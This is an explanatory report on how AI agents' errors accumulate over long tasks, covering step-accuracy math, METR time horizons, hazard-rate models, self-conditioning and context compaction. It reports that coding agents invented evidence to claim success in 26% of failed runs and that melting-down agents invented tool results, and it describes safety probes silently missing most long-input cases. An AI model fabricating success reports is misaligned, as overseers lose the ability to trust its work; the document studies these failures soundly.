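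When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they don't penalise wrong answers. Rates on the test can change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that guessing increased. The test also covers only factual questions, and declining to answer them is a different skill from noticing a change of conditions or foreseeing failure partway through a task.

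### When the detector meets new conditions

Distribution shift can also affect detectors trained on data. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a larger model's internal activity to detect a certain kind of input, so it takes very little compute to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained the probes on short inputs and conversations with several turns, but mostly not on very long inputs.

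| Probe | Missed in short inputs | Missed in long inputs | Missed in multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| New design chosen by the researchers | 9% | 3% | 26% |

The standard probe takes a weighted average over the whole input, so a few telling words can be outweighed by hundreds of thousands of others. The new design averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This nearly eliminated the problem with long inputs but helped much less with conversations, even though the training data included conversations. The standard probe also raised no false alarms on long inputs, so an operator who reviewed only its alerts would not have noticed that it was missing most of the cases it was meant to find.

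## How fast do errors accumulate as a task gets longer?

Each step an agent takes is another chance to make a mistake, and no monitor catches every one. How quickly the risk of failure grows depends on what happens after a mistake. The simplest calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail.

### Independent steps and no recovery

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the others, and a single error means failure. The chance of completing *n* steps is then pⁿ. To find the length at which an agent succeeds with probability *s*, set pⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

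n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% length | 99% length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks about ten times longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the optimistic conclusion that the length of achievable tasks can keep doubling even when progress appears to be slowing on short tests. For example, a rise in step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.95% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that an agent can finish half the time.

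An agent with 99% step accuracy has an even chance of completing 69 steps, but it can complete only one step with 99% reliability, as the last column shows.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in 2023 to argue that ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, could not be made reliable. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, an answer of *n* tokens is acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. With an error rate of 1% per token, only about one 1,000-token answer in 23,000 would be acceptable. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

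The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the size of *e* and assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. The formula puts no lower limit on *e*. For half of all 100,000-token answers to be acceptable, *e* would have to be about seven in a million, which is demanding but not impossible.

Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps several models could complete on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary with a number for each of many common words, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. DeepSeek-V3 completed fewer than four steps when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version that reasons before answering, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. GPT-5 reached more than 2,100, which under the formula means about one error in 3,000 steps. All these models date from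 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current ones, but they do show that the technology does not have a fixed error rate.

Whether errors are independent matters just as much, because when they cluster in a few runs, the other runs are less likely to fail than the average step accuracy implies. An agent might misunderstand 1% of its tasks from the start and get every step of those wrong, but make no mistakes on the others. Its average step accuracy would be 99%, and it would complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, while the formula predicts 37%.

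Assuming a constant error rate can also underestimate how fast errors accumulate. In the same running-total task, the open model Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step when it answered without reasoning beforehand. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have had an even chance of reaching step 69 without an error. But fewer than half its runs were still free of errors by step 15, so its accuracy averaged no more than about 95% per step. Part of the decline came from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones.

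### Adding recovery

The assumption that nothing corrects an error is the least realistic for an agent, which can read an error message and try again. A model with two states, correct and wrong, allows for this. At each step, let *a* be the chance that a correct state goes wrong and *b* the chance that the agent repairs a wrong one. If the run starts in a correct state, the chance that it is in a wrong one after *n* steps is

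wₙ = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ]

Suppose that at each step, 1% of the runs in a correct state go wrong and the agent repairs 20% of those in a wrong state. The share of runs in a wrong state is 3.3% after five steps and 4.7% after 20. It then settles at 0.01/0.21, or just under 5%, where new errors and repairs balance. Without repairs, the share would keep rising and reach 63% by step 100.

In this model, doubling the repair rate to 40% has the same effect as halving the error rate to 0.5%. Either change lowers the long-run share of wrong states to 2.4%. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices. In the Turner run, the agent never responded to the evidence of its mistake, so the repair rate *b* was effectively zero for that error.

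The model doesn't hold for irreversible actions, because no later step can undo them. Suppose that each step in a wrong state also carries a 1% chance of doing something permanent, such as sending a payment to the wrong person. The agent spends just under 5% of its time in wrong states, so the risk is about 0.05% per step. At that rate, about 36% of runs do permanent damage within 1,000 steps, and half do so by about step 1,500. The decline is exponential again, at about a twentieth of the original rate. Recovery lets the agent handle much longer tasks, but length still matters unless the agent's mistakes are reversible.

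### Learning from a teacher

Agents that learn by imitating a teacher are particularly bad at recovering from errors. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the result behind the quadratic growth described earlier.

Let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the teacher's choice at a given step, measured on situations that the teacher encountered. In a run of *T* steps, the learner makes its first departure at any particular step with probability at most ε. In the worst case, every step from then on is wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives

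expected wrong steps ≤ ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell state the limit as εT². This describes the same process as pⁿ, but εT² includes the damage after the first error, whereas pⁿ gives only the chance of making no errors.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the teacher's runs and then attempts the task itself. The teacher records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat the cycle. This gradually gives the learner examples of how to continue after its own mistakes.

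With DAgger, the expected loss grows roughly as *uT*ε if the teacher could recover from any single mistake with at most *u* wrong steps. With ε at 0.001, *T* at 200 and *u* at 5, that is one wrong step per run on average, compared with about 20 in the worst case for plain imitation. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because its ε is measured in the learner's own situations, which may be harder than the teacher's. DAgger also can't help with a mistake that even the teacher couldn't recover from, since *u* is then as large as the rest of the run.

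*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation need not get worse with task length as quickly as the older bound suggests. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher always makes the same choice in the same situation, and the learner has *M* possible rules, including the teacher's, from which it picks one that matches all *N* complete demonstrations. A rule that departs from the teacher somewhere in more than a fraction δ of runs would match all the demonstrations with probability below (1 − δ)ᴺ. With enough demonstrations, the learner is therefore very unlikely to pick such a rule.

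With a million possible rules and 1,000 demonstrations, one can be 95% sure that the chosen rule departs from the teacher in at most about 1.7% of runs, whatever the length of the runs. The same limit applies when the learner acts alone, because until its first departure, its run is identical to one the teacher would have produced.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose ε is an error rate per step. Foster and colleagues show that learning from complete demonstrations can lower ε as runs get longer. If a learner departs from its teacher at most once in a run, and does so in 1.7% of runs, ε is 1.7% divided by *T*, and the quadratic limit ε*T*² becomes 0.017*T*, which is linear. Foster and colleagues also found that correcting the learner's own runs, as DAgger does, offers no guaranteed improvement without further assumptions. But longer demonstrations take more work to collect, and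 a task that needs a new rule at each stage has far more possible rules to choose between.

The argument also relies on the learner being able to match the teacher exactly. A language model can do this because it picks from a fixed list of tokens, but a robot that sets a steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the physical system would settle down when left alone. In places the teacher never visited, the learner's corrections can push the system the wrong way. If each step enlarged an error by 10%, an error of one millimetre would grow to about 14 metres after 100 steps.

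The proof covers learners whose actions are a smooth and fixed function of the current state. The result need not hold for more complicated policies, or when the teacher's runs in the training data cover a wide enough range of situations. Experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues support two methods already popular in robotics: committing to several actions at a time, and drawing actions from a learned distribution (a diffusion policy).

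### Time horizons

These theories don't show how real agents' success declines as tasks get longer. The best-known data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a human expert, while the formulas above count steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

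METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, and when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

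METR also distinguishes a long task from a series of short ones. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore doesn't reach a ten-hour horizon just by repeating what it can already do.

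*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability (a lower *a*, in the terms used above) and a better ability to adapt to mistakes (a higher *b*), along with better reasoning and tool use.

### A constant hazard rate

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of METR's results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, success declines like the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life:

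P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

This is the same formula, pⁿ, but n is minutes of human time instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given the noise in the data.

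People fit the curve less well. In METR's data, human success was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would imply about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data mixed people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

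### A falling hazard rate

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one parameter, *k*:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. When *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and when it is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for an ageing machine. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model. An extra parameter always improves the fit, so Ord found the consistency of these estimates more persuasive than the better fit.

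The estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. Successive models had lower hazard rates overall, but *k* had changed little. Its value matters a lot to anyone who needs an agent to succeed more than half the time. The table shows what the formula gives for three agents with the same 10-hour 50% horizon.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
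| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 30 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower *k* raises the success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. It also makes high reliability harder to reach. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon if *k* is 1, but about three years after if *k* is 0.6.

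The 30 seconds is a rough estimate, and the 0.4 seconds for a human-like *k* is rougher still, because both come from extending a curve far beyond most of the data used to fit it. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, which would turn 30 seconds into 10 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as a more plausible account of how failures arise, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

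METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be sensitive to broken tasks. If the scoring were faulty on one task in 100, for example, even a perfect agent could score only 99%.

The gap between people and agents is uncertain too, and different summaries of much the same data can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, as it would if its *k* were lower and closer to that of people. Ord expected the reanalysis to show this, but the estimated *k* was similar to that of other agents, which he found puzzling. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* used the slope of METR's logistic curve instead and said that the model had basically caught up with people.

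### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard rate in METR's data doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail the longer they work, perhaps because they learn about the task as they go. The data record whether an agent succeeded on tasks of various lengths, and the analysis infers the hazard rate by comparing short tasks with long ones. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling hazard rate.

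Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. The hazard rate is constant within each group.

| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall | Predicted by a constant rate with the same 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 75% | 87% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 99% | 62% | 76% |
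| 5 hours | 3% | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 93% | 47% | 25% |

Overall success is lower than a constant hazard rate predicts for tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and higher for longer ones, which is the pattern Ord reports. The apparent hazard rate falls from 0.35 failures per hour at the start to 0.03 after five hours, although the rate for each individual run does not fall. The apparent rate drops because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed by then, and most of the remaining runs are on easy ones.

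METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such mixing is substantial. The agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, all six attempts would have succeeded on only 1.6% of tasks and failed on another 1.6%.

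Retrying helps less when the same tasks keep failing. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of first attempts and the operator can reliably recognise success. If attempts are independent, a second attempt raises the success rate to 75%. If a third of tasks always fail, a third always succeed and the rest succeed half the time, a second attempt raises it only to 58%. In the second case, the operator would do better to find out which tasks the agent cannot do.

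In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, every step was about equally difficult, and accuracy fell during the run for models that answered without reasoning first. A *k* below 1 in METR's data is therefore compatible with agents becoming more error-prone during a run, provided that the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, but the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A flat stretch like this would also affect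 estimates of *k*, because success would fall little over that range regardless of how errors accumulated during the runs.

### The newest horizons

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after expanding the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written after she joined METR, gives a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

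| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the test has few tasks that the strongest models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other lengths are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

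METR returned to the subject in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update included longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the leading models' horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

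The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

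Other biases affect the horizons in opposite directions. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its human times are probably too long already, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Chen and colleagues treat the trend as a measurement rather than a law because researchers dispute what counts as the same task for different generations of models.

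Most of METR's tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Work that calls for judgment is harder to score and seems harder for agents. Faisal reports that the newest models still fall short of people on such open-ended tasks, and that OpenAI admits the same gap in its own data. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a company predicting whether an agent will succeed needs to know the kind of work as well as its length.

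## How does one mistake lead to others in an agent's run?

An agent's mistake can affect later steps because it leaves something behind, such as a wrong answer in the history, an assumption that later work builds on, or a damaged file. The remedy depends on what remains. For instance, clearing the history removes a wrong answer from the model's input but doesn't repair a damaged file.

### Wrong answers in the history

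In the running-total task described earlier, Qwen3-32B became less accurate as it worked through the words without reasoning beforehand. Length alone might have explained this, because models often do worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. To separate length from self-conditioning, the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones in the same format. They made a chosen share of these wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the planted errors. An answer counted as correct if it added the next number correctly to the recorded total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the recorded total was 40 when it should have been 38, and the next number was 5, an answer of 45 counted as correct.

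Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Length affected larger models much less. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link between the effect of planted errors and models' useful ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, since a history full of mistakes also provides a pattern.

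Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped a model that did not reason, but this works only when the model no longer needs anything in the older turns. Prompting models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks took up space in the input and introduced new errors.

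GPT-5's figure of 2,176 steps comes from a separate test, in which a model received all the words in one message and had to get the total right at least 80% of the time. At a constant error rate, an 80% chance of completing that many steps correctly implies about one error in 10,000 steps. The input contained no earlier answers, so this test doesn't measure whether GPT-5's own mistakes would mislead it.

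Reasoning does not fully prevent one mistake from leading to others. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 of the harder problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
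|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Qwen3-32B's performance dropped sharply here, although reasoning had protected Qwen3 models from planted errors in the running-total task. This may be because a model can keep a running total without examining its old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues' prompt made it study the wrong solution. An agent debugging its own code similarly has to look at what it has already tried.

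The researchers also used a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After seeing a wrong solution, models made attempts that were structurally more similar to it than attempts made from scratch. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. When GPT-OSS-20B revised its own answers repeatedly, it became less accurate, while a majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate.

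The strongest models lost far less. On a similar set of problems from 2024, GPT-5 gave only one fewer correct answer out of 160 after one wrong draft. This mechanism is probably much weaker in newer models, though Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on mathematics. Its importance in ordinary agent work is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. But an agent can also repeat a mistake simply because it has no better approach, and the two causes are hard to tell apart in a log.

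### Assumptions made too early

A wrong answer in the history often starts as a guess about something the model has not yet been told. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 instructions into small pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. In the last piece, the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the answer five hours, so the model has to abandon its earlier answer.

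Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over a conversation than when the model received it all at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95% of their original score when the pieces arrived together as a list. The models also lost little ability. A model's score in its best conversations fell by only 16%, while the gap between its best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer answers, which tended to contain more assumptions.

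GPT-4o scored 91% when it received the pieces as a list and 59% when they arrived one at a time. When they arrived one at a time but a final message repeated them all, it scored 77%. That message contained the same information as the list, so the 14-point difference between 91% and 77% was presumably due to the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because of a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of capability. The small fall in best-case scores fits that view, as does a training result from Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026). In *Found in Conversation*, they trained small open models to answer a gradually revealed request as they would answer a complete one, which brought the models to between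 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. Training can therefore largely remove the problem, but in May 2026 the same researchers wrote that even frontier models still had it.

An agent working alone gets missing facts from files and commands, and it can commit to a wrong assumption just as early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 tasks in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the runs failed. In each failed run, the researchers marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels, and two people checked each run and decided the final labels.

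Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half were beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign typically came at about step 16, and the median run lasted 27 steps. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, shorter than the difference between the two medians, though in 239 runs it was more than ten.

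In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong directory. The problem surfaced at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository in that directory.

Unverified assumptions of this kind caused 31% of decisive errors, more than any other category. Missing knowledge caused 24%, and neglect of a stated requirement caused 15%. Of the runs that succeeded, 71% recovered from at least one mistake. Those recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts at recovery took 12. After the point where a run could no longer succeed, agents spent 39% of their remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. In 26% of failed runs, the agent invented evidence to support a claim of success,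 usually after that point. A program or agent that later accepted this claim would inherit a new error.

The people labelling these runs knew how each one had ended, which can make an early step look more decisive than it was. The point of no return is also only the point after which the agent did not recover, though it might have been able to. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reduces the reliance on hindsight by continuing a run many times from different points and measuring how often the agent still succeeds. Across 47 coding runs, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through and was never the last step. Zhao and colleagues' medians give about 26%, so the two methods agree well.

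Some early errors happen because an agent chooses whatever looks best for the next step alone. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents on planning problems with no randomness, so bad luck could not explain a failure. Agents that scored one step at a time left the correct path early and rarely returned to it, while agents that looked several moves ahead often recovered, regardless of where they made their first error.

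### Damage that travels through files

Errors can also accumulate when the model sees none of its earlier answers. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, starts a new session for every edit, so errors can pass from one edit to the next only through the files.

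Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. A model might split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. If it does both perfectly, it ends up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure damage by comparing the result with the original instead of writing reference answers. A separate program for each field scores the result by comparing content rather than wording. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits.

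| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 80% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 79% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 62% | 48% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 19% | 15% | 96% |

The three strongest models lost an average of 25% of the content after 20 edits, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. About 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops, in which a single round trip cut the score by at least ten points. The last column counts the runs with such a drop. The averages decline smoothly because the drops happened at different times in different documents. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it, which is harder to notice because nothing is missing.

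The losses added up but did not appear to accelerate, so the result is evidence of accumulating errors but not of error amplification. If every round trip had removed the same fraction as the first, Claude Opus 4.6 would have finished at 55% instead of 73%. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that difficult documents lose much of their content early. The damage continued past 20 edits, and GPT-5.4 was down to 59% after 100.

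Scores also varied greatly with the length and field of the document. GPT-5.4's final score was 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Giving four of the models tools for reading files, writing them and running code lowered their final scores by an average of six points. These models still rewrote many files directly instead of using code, and the tools gave them more text to process.

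In May 2026, after the paper had attracted a lot of discussion, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of one way of working, with little human checking between steps, and not as a measure of overall capability or user satisfaction. It puts the loss at roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, and at under 1% on average for Python. It adds that the experiment's simple tools do not represent production systems, which can reduce the damage by checking the work as they go. These limits are reasonable, but the clarification does not include measurements of how much such checks help.

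The published scores only cover models up to early 2026. The final score rose from 15% to 72% in the sixteen months between the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table, so current models may well do better still. Later tests of other kinds suggest the problem remains. *WordEval* (2026), published in November, tested eight agents on Microsoft Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to coordinate several edits in one document. Snorkel AI runs a benchmark in which agents keep extending a codebase. GPT-6 Astra solved 16% of the stages under its strictest scoring, compared with 69% when only the core requirements counted. Neither test separates the effect of earlier mistakes from the difficulty of the current step.

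### Instructions lost in a summary

As tasks get longer, forgetting becomes a more common cause of failure. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages across four settings, including databases and web browsing, and collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Planning errors and forgetting, such as losing track of a constraint, became the main causes of failure as tasks required more actions. A language model labelled the causes, and the researchers checked its labels against experts' on 40 runs.

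An agent can lose a constraint during compaction, when the harness replaces older history with a shorter version, often a summary. Compaction lets the agent work on a task whose full record would not fit in its input, but Chen and colleagues note in their survey that it poses some risk to correctness. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a prompt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has used to request a concise handover note from the model, covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. The agent then continues from that note.

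Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a database but leave the billing table alone. If compaction produces a summary that accurately lists the tables already tidied and those still to do but omits this condition, the agent will treat the billing table like any other. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that people had confirmed were still in force when compaction took place, and the summaries contradicted only three. They therefore lose constraints almost entirely by omission, which leaves the agent no conflict to notice.

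*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary, by restating the agent's situation in a new voice, can also change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. A guess from an hour ago might come back as an established fact. An agent that doesn't know what the summary left out has little reason to look for it. Some harnesses tell the agent that compaction has happened, and others keep the full history in a separate store that the agent can search.

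The instructions for writing the summary vary too. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares a general prompt from Anthropic, which has no separate section for constraints, with one from the coding agent Pi, which has a section for constraints and preferences. A stronger model may write better summaries, but the risk of losing a condition also depends on the harness, and it recurs with every summary in a long run.

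Discarding history can also help by removing failed attempts that would make the model more likely to repeat the same mistake, which is why hiding old turns helped in the running-total experiment. The hidden turns in that task contained no important instructions. A harness for real work has to remove failed attempts but keep instructions such as the condition about the billing table, even when both appear in the same part of the conversation.

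### Runs that fall apart

In some very long runs, the agent stops making any sensible attempt at the task. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Failures typically began when the agent misunderstood its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it had not. The agent then got stuck in a loop of irrelevant activity or abandoned the business. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most capable model tested, failed badly in some runs. Running out of memory did not seem to be the cause, because agents generally stopped making progress well after their memory had filled up.

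*Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this kind of collapse a meltdown. The agent goes from coherent but wrong to looping, contradicting itself and inventing tool results. The paper detects meltdowns by tracking how varied the agent's recent tool calls are. The Turner run only partly fits this description. The agent repeated itself, but its reports of waiting were all consistent with its false belief that it had asked the right person.

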